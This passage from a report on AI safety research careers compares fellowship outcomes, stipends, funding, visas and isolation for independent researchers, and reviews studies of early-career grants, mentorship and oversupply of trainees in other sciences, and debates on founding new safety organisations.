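Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, used a similar approach. An AI agent searched for past participants in Kairos programmes who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each match by hand. They found around 80 people at organisations Kairos regards as central to the field. Kairos calls this a conservative estimate but does not say how many participants it looked up, so we can't calculate a success rate. SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round. Kairos published the estimate of 80 while announcing a $50 million grant and ten job openings,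 when it had reason to emphasise good news.

According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Astra is a five-month programme in Berkeley that pays $8,400 a month. Constellation does not give the size of that cohort or explain how it arrived at the figure. The claim is still believable, because many of the mentors work at organisations that are hiring, and Constellation expects many fellows to join one of them. Michael Chen, for example, worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. The share of fellows who find work in the field therefore depends partly on how many jobs their mentors' organisations can offer.

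Data on company fellowships have an advantage as evidence because a company knows which fellows it hired without having to ask them. Anthropic states in an advertisement for a newer fellowship in economics and policy that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. It also reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work from the programme. Anthropic says it has helped many others into safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. A fellow whom Anthropic turned down and who then spent a year on grants would not appear in any of these figures.

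### After a funded extension

Fellows who stay on after the main programme are in much the same position as people on stipends, but with more support. The best-documented group is from 2024, when 50 MATS fellows applied to continue for four months from April and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside money, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Those accepted had less frequent contact with a mentor than during the main programme, but they had regular meetings with a research manager and, in many cases, a desk in London or Berkeley.

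MATS followed up 18 of the 36 about five months after the extension ended. Six were doing independent research, four were working on PhDs and three were unemployed. One had co-founded Decode Research, a safety organisation. MATS says in its summary that 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, and later that about 17% had jobs at "established" organisations. Both figures could be right, because the second may include someone who had joined a frontier company in a role unrelated to safety. On either figure, at most about three of the 18 had the kind of job nearly all of them had hoped for. MATS found nobody who had planned to join a frontier company and clearly succeeded.

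These results are much worse than the alumni survey's, where 49% were employed in the field. Five months is a short time to find a job, and some of the strongest fellows may have gone straight into one without needing an extension. The sample is also very small. Unemployment would be 8% if all 18 people who did not take part in the follow-up had jobs or PhD places, and 58% if none did.

MATS saw the three unemployed alumni as a sign that it had partly failed to prepare participants for life after the programme. It found that people who struggled often had no backup plan, or lacked the technical skills or research experience that employers wanted. In an earlier survey, near the end of the extension, most of the 16 respondents had worried about lacking the experience they needed. They said the leading companies required three to five years of engineering experience, which a few months of research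 doesn't provide.

The extension went better as research. Around three-quarters of the fellows published something, counting blog posts and code. In one place, MATS reports that 57% of those who published got into a conference, which would be 43% of the cohort. In another, it reports that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Many fellows said they had only just built up momentum when the main ten-week programme ended, and that the extension was often the only time they produced work outsiders could evaluate. If so, a three-month stipend may end just before the recipient has any work to show.

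Extensions have since become longer and more common. In 2025, 75 of 98 fellows in one cohort were continuing for six months. For autumn 2026, MATS advertised $7,680 a month for living costs and $8,000 for computing during an extension. A full year comes to about $92,000 before computing costs. Fellows also get a mentor and a research manager, which a stipend does not provide. There seems to be no follow-up comparable to the 2024 one for these longer extensions, so it is unclear whether the extra months lead to more jobs.

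### John Wentworth and Richard Möhn

Personal accounts give details that surveys miss, but people tend to write them when they are doing well or have just given up. Someone who finished two adequate projects and then took an ordinary software job has little reason to write one.

John Wentworth wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* in 2021, when he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried various things and received his first grant about a year later. He guessed that someone with similar knowledge who had wanted to do this work from the start would have needed only a few months.

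Wentworth argued for working alone because he thought that researchers didn't yet have the right concepts for thinking about alignment, so the field needed people who weren't committed to the strategies of established organisations. He took ideas from systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He warned that a newcomer with the same background as everyone else would probably repeat something others had tried. But an independent researcher with an unusual approach has to explain it repeatedly, from the beginning, to readers who don't share its assumptions.

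This writing also helps people get funding. Wentworth reports that, in Habryka's rough model, people who got alignment grants from the Long-Term Future Fund needed an unusually clear proposal, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed they understood the problem. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on the writing, because good proposals were rare and newcomers knew few people. His own application took just a day, but only because he had already explained his research at length online.

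He also guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly explain the most important problems and how they would solve them got funded. He made that guess in 2021, when, by his account, the fund complained of having too few good projects. A year and a half later, the fund had raised its standard sharply. His advice on what to write may still be good, but he was describing the odds in an unusually generous period.

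Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment*, from March 2020, describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months of that time. For much of the rest, he worked part-time and built software that he hoped would persuade particular organisations to hire him. None did, though he stressed that people had treated him well and that he blamed only himself.

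Möhn lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and did not want to move for family reasons. He rarely met other researchers, missed the best events and felt he lacked the time and money for the next best. AI Safety Camp accepted him for a camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find funding for the three months it would take. By his own account, his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying him, and he had not got to know people who could have recommended him to other funders.

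His explanation of what went wrong changed within a year. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired before studying the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that learning through projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, perhaps programming languages, which already interested him. Both explanations are plausible, but his change of mind is a reason to be careful with any single account of why a career failed.

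Möhn's departure was also less final than it sounds. By that autumn he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, and the LessWrong page for *I'm leaving AI alignment* indicates that he later got involved with Ashgro, which sponsors projects. A survey in mid-2020 would have recorded him as having left the field, but one today might count him as working in it, though not as a researcher.

### Income, tax and visas

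Stipends vary a good deal. Arb Research estimated in 2024, using the Long-Term Future Fund's grants database, that supporting a researcher cost about $80,000 a year and that retraining grants averaged $53,000 a year. Wentworth's income was a little above $80,000, and Möhn's $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, was between the two estimates. However, annual rates overstate the income of people who go months between grants. Nine months at Möhn's rate would be $45,000, spread over four years.

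Uncertainty about funding can matter as much as the amount. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had applied for years to every AI safety job compatible with their constraints, and had tried short-term grants but found them "too stressful". Grant renewals also depend on funders that may not last. MATS names six funders that have paid its alumni for independent research, and one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed.

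Some people can bear this much more easily than others. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without any stipend. They presumably had savings, a working partner or a university place to return to. People with none of these may never have applied, so a survey of alumni probably understates how often money keeps people out.

More people now seem willing to take the risk. Kairos reports that people are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. It estimates that the participants it considers most promising, perhaps a tenth of those at SPAR, now start doing useful work within 5 to 9 months, compared with one to three years when it began in 2024. It attributes much of the change to a stronger sense of urgency. It gives no figures for how the others who gave up a degree or a salary are doing.

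Tax makes grants harder to compare with salaries. In the United States, self-employed people owe extra payroll taxes and usually can't claim unemployment benefit when the work ends. Some other countries exempt certain research grants from income tax if the researcher isn't providing a service to the funder. A $50,000 grant can therefore be worth less than a $50,000 salary in one country and more in another, and a newcomer may need professional advice to find out which.

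Visas affect where people can work and whom they meet. About half of MATS fellows are international. Almost half of those on the 2024 extension worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons, even though MATS had offices in two cities. MATS says a visa for independent research in London could last up to six months, while US visits were typically limited to three. Fellows from outside the US consistently described location as a problem, and some mentioned a lack of nearby research communities, for example in India.

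Fellowships don't always solve the problem. MATS supports applications for J-1 visas, which allow people to come to the US for exchange programmes. Anthropic says it cannot currently sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already be allowed to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada. Someone in Möhn's position could therefore be good enough for a fellowship but legally unable to accept it.

MATS designed its new Residency partly for people whom short, uncertain funding doesn't suit. It will pay experienced researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own research for 6 to 24 months (MATS, 2026). Residents will also receive health insurance, a pension scheme and paid holiday, with no fixed limit on computing. MATS will help with visas and pay up to $25,000 towards relocation, including eligible costs for a partner and children. Even without the insurance, the lowest salary is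 well above what Wentworth earned. But residents must spend at least a third of their time in an office in Berkeley, London or Washington, so the Residency would not have helped Möhn stay in Kagoshima.

### Isolation, feedback and references

Fellows and grantees repeatedly mention loneliness. A MATS alumnus in the 2024 survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said connections from the fellowship made it bearable. Some fellows felt more isolated on the extension than during the main programme, even with colleagues within reach. They advised later fellows to find collaborators early, plan for a mentor who might be absent, and introduce themselves to people in the office even if it felt awkward. Remote fellows couldn't follow the last suggestion. In Japan, Möhn dealt with isolation by organising an online group where alignment researchers could work on their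 writing together.

Isolation affects the research too. Möhn could tell whether his software worked, but he was full of doubt about whether his research was useful. More feedback would have helped, but he would have needed funding for the time and relationships it required. Wentworth noticed that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work. A newcomer who gets no response can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or nobody read it. Wentworth recommended writing to people directly, which made them much more likely to respond.

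An expert can support a newcomer's full-time research with only a little of their own time. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes starting full-time alignment research that January. Her career had given her a deep background in computer science and software engineering, but she had gaps elsewhere. Her full-time job is to understand Wentworth's work, and explaining it to her is a side project for him. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. Not every newcomer could learn as much from a few hours, and few could persuade a researcher to spend that time on them without a programme to introduce them.

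Research managers can fill part of the gap. Extension fellows found them more helpful than they had during the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. The managers helped with planning, accountability and morale, and some helped to refine technical ideas. They could also have prevented duplicated effort. In one case, new fellows set out to extend an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. An independent researcher on a six-month grant could lose a similar amount of time without ever realising it.

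Researchers who lack feedback also end up without references. Möhn had nobody who knew his work well enough to persuade the two funds. Kairos is testing a shared database called Talent Commons, where programmes can record what they know about participants and job applicants. Candidates will be able to see and add to their own profiles, or leave the system. The database could make an unknown researcher easier to find, but a profile without a mentor's assessment will probably not reassure an employer who wants one.

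### Short projects and unfashionable ideas

A researcher on a six-month grant needs something to show before the next application. In the 2024 survey, an alumnus with about ten ideas for independent projects planned to start with the quicker and more tractable ones, especially those connected to other people's research, so that the results would not be forgotten. This plan is sensible for someone who needs readers and references, but if most people on stipends follow it, difficult questions that take two years will get less attention than they deserve.

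Conference dates add to the pressure. The 2024 extension officially began on 1 April, and NeurIPS submissions closed on 22 May. MATS found that such dates shaped how fellows approached their work, and considered adding more milestones tied to them because many fellows would have benefited from clearer schedules. A deadline after seven weeks helps fellows who tend to drift, but it also favours experiments that can be finished in that time.

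Braun argues in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that both jobs and funding discourage ambition, and he wishes the typical AI safety researcher would choose harder problems. He wanted to celebrate people whose ambitious research has not worked out, since they get little money or recognition. A commenter agrees that narrow projects are valuable, particularly for new researchers, as long as people know why they are choosing them. The commenter adds that leading interpretability researchers could advise on far more funding proposals than they are asked about. If so, funders could get help judging risky projects and support more of them.

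Alumni surveys and funders' lists of successes seldom include failed projects. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) is a rare account of them. The writer spent a sabbatical learning about AI safety, partly through independent projects in different areas. Some produced useful results, including a piece on sparse autoencoders. The writer abandoned others quickly but published what there was to learn from them. Trying several areas and dropping what doesn't work is a reasonable way for a newcomer to find a direction, but Möhn took a similar approach and later regretted starting from scratch with each new project. The difference may be how soon a person settles on one area and whether anybody is waiting for results.

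For established researchers, the freedom to choose their own research can outweigh all these drawbacks. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* is by a researcher who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, to look for grants. The researcher still thought some research should be secret, but felt somewhat burned out after doing so much secret research. The researcher planned to study when an AI system would want to preserve safety-relevant properties in other AI systems and when people could justifiably trust such a system, and also hoped to clear up confusion about concepts such as human values. A project like that has no obvious end date, and few employers would advertise a job for it.

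Independent researchers can also become mentors. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes how one used funding in 2025, partly to lead four people through an AI Safety Camp project. Two of them became co-authors of a paper, and the group kept meeting weekly after the camp. The researcher recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos explaining the research, but turned out to be bad at this. In an organisation, a colleague might have taken over the recordings. The researcher published the update mainly because Manifund asked for one.

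The Residency's Anchor track is meant to offer this freedom with more security. It is for independent researchers with an established research programme and no obvious home for it. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* promises them one to two years, staff help with computing and operations, and wide latitude in what they study. It also says that a fixed publication schedule should not disrupt their concentration. They will have a review every 12 weeks and, after the first block, check-ins with another resident every two weeks. These could provide the feedback that people on stipends lack or bring back the pressure for quick results, depending on the consequences of a bad review.

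The first residents start in early 2027. MATS will take at most 30 a year across all three tracks and expects applicants to have a substantial body of work, so most people who have just finished a fellowship will not get into the Residency. For people whose main obstacle is money or computing power, MATS suggests a grant.

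## Studies of fellowships and mentorship in other sciences

There seems to be no controlled trial of AI safety stipends, but government funders in other sciences have awarded thousands of early-career grants and kept the scores of the applicants they rejected. Researchers have used these records to follow funded and rejected applicants, in some cases for more than a decade.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

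Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund scores applications from 0 to 100 and pays everyone who gets at least 70. Five years later, 60% of grantees and 20% of rejected applicants work in research. That 40-point difference is poor evidence of the grants' effect, because the fund chose the stronger applicants. But someone who scored 69 is probably much like someone who scored 70, and could have been funded if a reviewer had been slightly more generous. If 9 of the 20 people who scored 70 to 72 are in research, compared with 7 of the 20 who scored 67 to 69, the estimated effect of the grant is 10 percentage points (45% minus 35%).

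Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. They usually fit a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump between them there, since people with 72 points are still a little stronger on average than people with 67. The method works best if the funder sticks to the cutoff and nobody raises a favourite's score to get them over it. Its results apply only to borderline applicants, so they don't show what a grant does for an outstanding one. The method also compares winning the grant with whatever rejected applicants did instead, which may include winning a different grant.

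The method needs a lot of people. With 20 on each side of the cutoff, the true effect in the example could be anywhere from about −20 to +40 points. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take nearly 400 on each side. A MATS cohort is far smaller, so MATS would have to combine many cohorts. The Long-Term Future Fund had more applicants, but its changing standard makes the cutoff hard to locate.

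### What an early grant changes

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, pays for fellowships for recent PhD graduates. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for these fellowships from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff gave much the same result as an ordinary regression on the whole sample.

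A stipend in AI safety could have a larger effect than an NIH fellowship, because a rejected NIH applicant could often do similar work on a supervisor's grant, whereas someone who is refused a stipend may have to return to an unrelated job. But the effect could be smaller if the stipend only pays for six months of working alone, since NIH fellows already had a doctorate, a laboratory and a supervisor.

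Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, studied people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. It raised the chance of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. That is one additional independent researcher for every 16 to 22 fellowships. If stipends of $50,000 worked equally well, a funder would spend roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million for each additional independent researcher, although the other grantees would also do some research.

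The Dutch research council awards grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs, strictly in order of score. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined the effect of these early grants by comparing the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers. Of these winners, 26% later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers.

Some of the losers had stopped trying. Only 40% applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and the difference was not due to people leaving academia or the country. Among those who applied, the success rates work out at 25% for the losers and 44% for the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, so their lower application rate accounts for nearly a third of the gap in grants won.

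Eight years after the first competition, the winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the losers, not counting the original €250,000. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. The grant seems to have helped people's careers without measurably improving their research.

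In the Netherlands, an early grant partly decided which of two similar people became a professor. This is a problem for anyone who judges a fellowship by how many alumni have jobs in the field, as MATS and Constellation do. If a stipend works the same way, the grantee gets a post that an equally good applicant would have filled, and the field gains little. The comparison with the Dutch grant is weaker where posts stay open for months because employers can't find anyone suitable. In that case, a stipend that prepares someone for the post adds a researcher.

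A later replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a much smaller advantage. It covers nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later got another grant, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Winners were more likely to apply again. For an applicant of average quality, the estimated chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection. Reviewers did not generally favour previous winners.

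The Dutch programme was the country's main source of money for young scientists, which may explain why winning or losing mattered so much there. In the replication, most of the funders had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one, and they could not see whether a rejected applicant had gone to a different funder. One referee pointed out that the model does not account for new fields emerging or funders moving towards them. This matters for AI safety, where an applicant's chances can change greatly within a year.

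Both studies suggest that funders should encourage people who narrowly miss out. Vincent Traag, who led the replication, told RoRI that funders often tell applicants only whether they succeeded, and could do more to show them how close they came (*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*). This would take little work for an AI safety fund, even one with too few staff to give detailed feedback.

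Other studies also find little effect on research output. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied applicants for early career funding from the UK's Medical Research Council. They weighted the applicants so that the funded and unfunded groups had similar recorded characteristics, but this can't correct for anything the records omit, such as ambition. Funded applicants later brought in more research income but did no better in publications or citations overall. But women who received funding improved their citations and influence more than women who did not. Some groups can therefore benefit a good deal even when the average effect is small. In AI safety, people without contacts in the field might be such a group, but nobody has tested this.

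*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that grants to young medical researchers in Russia produced no additional articles, citations or doctorates. The author found a small benefit after pooling the Russian results with studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark, but attributed it to winners who had published more from the start and whose output was already growing.

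None of these measures suits AI safety very well. A count of journal articles would miss much of its research, and an eight-year follow-up of people who received stipends in 2026 would not be ready until 2034, when the research agendas and jobs may be quite different.

### Whether rejection makes researchers stronger

The influential paper *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists whose NIH applications had scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next ten years, papers by those who narrowly missed funding and stayed in the NIH system were 21% more likely to become highly cited than papers by the narrow winners, even though the narrow winners had started with more NIH money.

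Comparing only the people who stayed in research can be misleading. For example, a group of ten narrow winners and a group of ten narrow losers might have the same range of ability. If all the winners carry on but only the five best losers do, the remaining losers will have a better average record than the winners, even though rejection improved nobody's work. Wang, Jones and Wang tried to correct for this, partly by removing the weakest winners until equal shares of both groups remained. The replication team showed with a simulation that this correction can fail if losers carry on only when their research is going well.

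The replication found the same pattern among people who applied again. But when the team counted everyone's papers after the first application, including those of people who never reapplied, the difference between narrow winners and narrow losers disappeared. The most likely explanation is that rejection led some people not to reapply, and those who did reapply were people whose work was going unusually well.

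AI safety funders could easily make the same mistake by treating the success of independent researchers who kept working after three rejections as evidence that rejection did no harm. A fair comparison would have to include people who took an ordinary software job after their first rejection.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

Studies of early-career grants mostly compare scientists who received more money with scientists who received less. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, instead compares two ways of funding accomplished life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses people instead of projects. It supports them for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and specify in advance what the scientist should deliver, and a scientist whose project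 fails will struggle to renew the grant.

The institute picks scientists who are already doing well, and there was no selection cutoff that would have let the three economists compare scientists just above it with those just below. They therefore compared the institute's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving the most weight to those who resembled the institute's choices. They tracked how each group's output changed after the appointments. The institute's scientists published about 39% more papers than expected, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often and had more failures.

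These results support the worry that short grants push people towards low-risk questions. They are weaker evidence for giving newcomers long stipends, because the institute's scientists already ran laboratories and had shown that they could choose good problems. A newcomer with five years of money and no supervisor could spend much of it on a bad problem. The institute also funded its scientists generously, so its patience may not explain the whole difference. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably the new MATS Residency.

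### What mentors pass on

The largest effects in this literature concern mentors. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) combined academic family trees with performance records from 1960 onwards, covering nearly 40,000 scientists according to Chemistry World. It compared people whose mentors later won a scientific prize with people whose mentors did not. Since the prizes came later, their prestige could not have helped the students at the time.

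According to *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become superstars in their field. The statistical models, which included factors other than mentorship, explained 34% to 44% of the variation in students' success.

Selection could account for much of this. Future prizewinners attract excellent applicants and can choose among them. No cutoff separates the students they accept from those they narrowly reject, and matching students on their records helps only if the records reflect what the mentor noticed in an interview. The outcomes are so rare that a fourfold increase may mean very few more people.

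Average benefits are more modest. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* summarises a meta-analysis of 166 studies, which found a correlation of 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success. Having a mentor is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in success (0.19 squared). The correlation with dropping out was −0.11. Most of these mentors were presumably not future prizewinners, and mentors in AI safety probably vary just as widely.

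Ma and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that students did their best work when they moved away from their mentor's topics and coauthored only a small share of their papers with the mentor. This suggests that a good mentor passes on something more general than expertise in a subject, perhaps how to choose a question and recognise when it isn't producing results. It may also mean that the most able students were the ones confident enough to choose their own topics.

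For AI safety, this favours working closely with a mentor first and independently afterwards. Most fellows start on a project in their mentor's area, which is sensible for three months. A stipend could then pay for the researcher's first piece of independent work. But the scientists in these records had usually spent years with their mentors, while a fellow who meets one for an hour a week over twelve weeks gets about twelve hours. Nobody knows how much research taste a person can learn in that time.

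Having more than one mentor may help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, analysed the careers of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students with several supervisors went on to supervise more students of their own than those with one. Students whose supervisors came from different specialities were more likely either to become very successful by this measure or never to supervise anyone. The measure counts the successors someone trains, which is different from doing good research and not obviously desirable in a crowded field.

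The timing of mentorship may matter too. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites a 2018 analysis of almost 19,000 researchers, mostly in and around neuroscience, in which postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate mentors. Trainees did well when they combined ideas from both mentors. A software engineer who moves into AI safety might also benefit from a second mentor from outside the first mentor's speciality, but the neuroscientists had finished a doctorate before they met their second mentor.

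### Too many trainees in biomedicine

In American biomedicine, training grew faster than permanent posts. According to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, a Research Council report recommended "restraint" in the growth of graduate programmes in the life sciences as early as 1998. The warning had little effect, and by 2016 Physics Today reported, in *US PhD production is flooding the market for professorships*, that there was less than one available position for every six people who earned a PhD in biomedicine.

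In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) used a measure from epidemiology to compare the number of PhD graduates with the number of academic jobs. The basic reproductive number, R₀, is the number of people one infected person infects. In their version, it is the number of PhDs one professor trains over a career. If the number of professorships is constant, only one of those PhDs can take the professor's place. For engineering in the US, they calculated an R₀ of 7.8, which means that about 13% of graduates could become professors.

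The ratio varies widely even within engineering. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (2024) gives averages for 2006 to 2021 that range from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, with biomedical engineering at 12.1. For engineering as a whole, the ratio rose by about 0.31 a year from 2006 and levelled off after 2015.

A high R₀ doesn't prove that a field trains too many people. *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates*, in Discover, argues that many graduates never wanted to be professors, so the sustainable R₀ is above one, perhaps well above. Engineers, for example, can use a doctorate in industry. The objection also applies to AI safety fellows, but it is less convincing for those who left a career to work on AI safety and would regard an ordinary software job as a failure.

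*Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* describes how American professors have been retiring later, which means newcomers wait longer for a post to fall vacant. In AI safety, most openings come from the field's growth rather than from people leaving.

This makes the field sensitive to a slowdown. Suppose a hypothetical field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom each mentor two fellows in each of two cohorts a year, or 80 fellows in total. If the field grows by 21% a year and 10% of its researchers leave, it has 31 openings, or one for every 2.6 fellows. If growth stops and the mentors take on the same number of fellows, it has 10 openings, or one for every eight fellows.

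More funding doesn't necessarily shorten the time researchers spend in postdoctoral posts. The US government decided in 1997 to increase the NIH's budget, which then doubled. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (2015) compares postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine with those in other sciences before and after the increase. The average time people had spent in their latest postdoctoral post rose by about four months in biomedicine and fell by about two elsewhere. Publications and conference presentations per person did not change significantly. The extra money seems to have kept biomedical researchers in these posts for longer, though other differences between the fields could have contributed.

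*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites evidence that people who took a postdoctoral post in biomedicine earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it. The post helped people get professorships, but their chances fell considerably as time passed, and longer appointments did not lead to better academic jobs. If AI safety works like biomedicine, funders should be more cautious about renewing a stipend for the third time than about making a first grant, unless the research itself is worth funding.

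Long dependence on grants also leaves people exposed when a funder changes its plans. In 2025 the NIH cancelled 2,291 active projects and froze another 1,534 grants. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, 2026) lists graduate students, postdoctoral fellows and assistant professors among the most vulnerable, because they typically rely on a single grant. Unlike independent researchers on stipends, most of them at least belonged to a university that might find them other work.

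AI safety could correct an oversupply faster than biomedicine did. A PhD takes years, so a student who enrols in a good job market may graduate into a bad one, while a three-month fellowship can admit fewer people in its next cohort. But biomedicine kept expanding despite decades of warnings, partly because professors relied on students and postdoctoral researchers for laboratory work. Fellowships have a milder version of the same incentive, since mentors get help with their projects and organisers raise money based on the number of people they train.

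## Arguments and models: individuals, new organisations or larger ones

A donor with $1 million for AI safety research could pay stipends, start a new organisation or help an existing one hire. Studies of funding in other sciences are little help with this choice, because they mostly compare people who won grants with people who did not. Funders, founders and researchers in AI safety have argued about the choice for years, mainly from their own experience.

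### New organisations for rejected applicants

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ the capable people they rejected. He had recently started an organisation, Apollo Research, and warned readers that this made him biased. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure roughly covers people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the higher one also includes those who could do so within half a year, given decent mentorship. The difference therefore consists mostly of people who need mentorship, which employers say they cannot spare.

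Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid". He thought that few people with a family or an established career would accept the risk, and that most people are happier and get more done in a team. He also had the impression, based only on anecdotes, that women were less willing than men to work independently.

One reader who commented fitted his description well. They had led a machine-learning team, then spent about a year and a half doing alignment research alone, with help from a small grant, while many organisations rejected their applications. They were considering an ordinary part-time job in order to have colleagues. They later added that their comment had put them in touch with a good position. This contact seems to have helped their career more than another grant would have.

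Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer starter packages of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, so that groups of up to five could work together for about a year. The groups could begin by replicating or extending other people's research, and disband if the work went badly. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, because most members would otherwise not be doing safety research at all. That is plausible for the junior members, but less so for a leader who could have supervised several people at an existing organisation.

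Funders who replied to Hobbhahn's essay were cautious about new organisations. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants, said Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain or do a PhD. Seed grants often led to complications, especially with young founders. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that even if donations doubled, the fund would support more independent researchers before it supported most new organisations.

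The Long-Term Future Fund's successor has moved closer to Hobbhahn's position. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it argued that the field has many programmes for training people and far fewer for starting organisations. It cited an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. Organisations take time to build, so early attempts need funding before that money arrives. A first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. EA Funds also argued that the number of founders isn't fixed, because months of uncertain fundraising put off people with secure jobs. Making funding easier to get would probably produce more attempts, but nobody knows how good the additional founders would be.

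### Whether more founders would help

Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He reported that applications from fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and those from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of people working in research grew only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, fellowship applications would have grown nearly sixfold and the number of researchers would have only doubled. Kidd blamed the gap partly on the low status of people who build organisations.

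The rapid growth in mentor applications is some evidence against the view that supervision is the main shortage. But MATS turns down most people who apply to mentor, and guiding a fellow for an hour a week is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Many researchers may be willing to mentor but unwilling, or not yet able, to manage.

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, thought junior people should generally not found organisations. A founder constantly has to make hard judgements with nobody to defer to, and may not learn for a long time that one was wrong. Nanda struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that people learn to found organisations by doing it. He pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. The example is a good one,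 but Kidd could choose it because MATS's decision to approach Nanda had worked out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, worried that as a field gains money and prestige, it attracts more applicants who learn to imitate whatever its funders look for, which makes everyone's applications less informative. He thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, citing better coding scores, job placements and ratings from mentors. Habryka answered that those measures would also improve if MATS were selecting people who were good at machine learning but cared less about the risks. A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought the later group was slightly weaker overall, though the earlier one had more very weak fellows. Kidd and Habryka may both be right, because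 they value different abilities.

Expanding an existing organisation requires no new founder. Habryka said that if growth were the only aim, people could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can absorb a lot of talent, though he thought the consequences would often be bad. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay had once preferred larger organisations because they already have managers and operations staff, but concluded after talking to people at several of them that growth was harder than it looked. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others. Hobbhahn thought that people should normally join an existing organisation and help it grow. His case for new organisations depended on existing ones being unable to grow fast enough.

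### Supervision before independence

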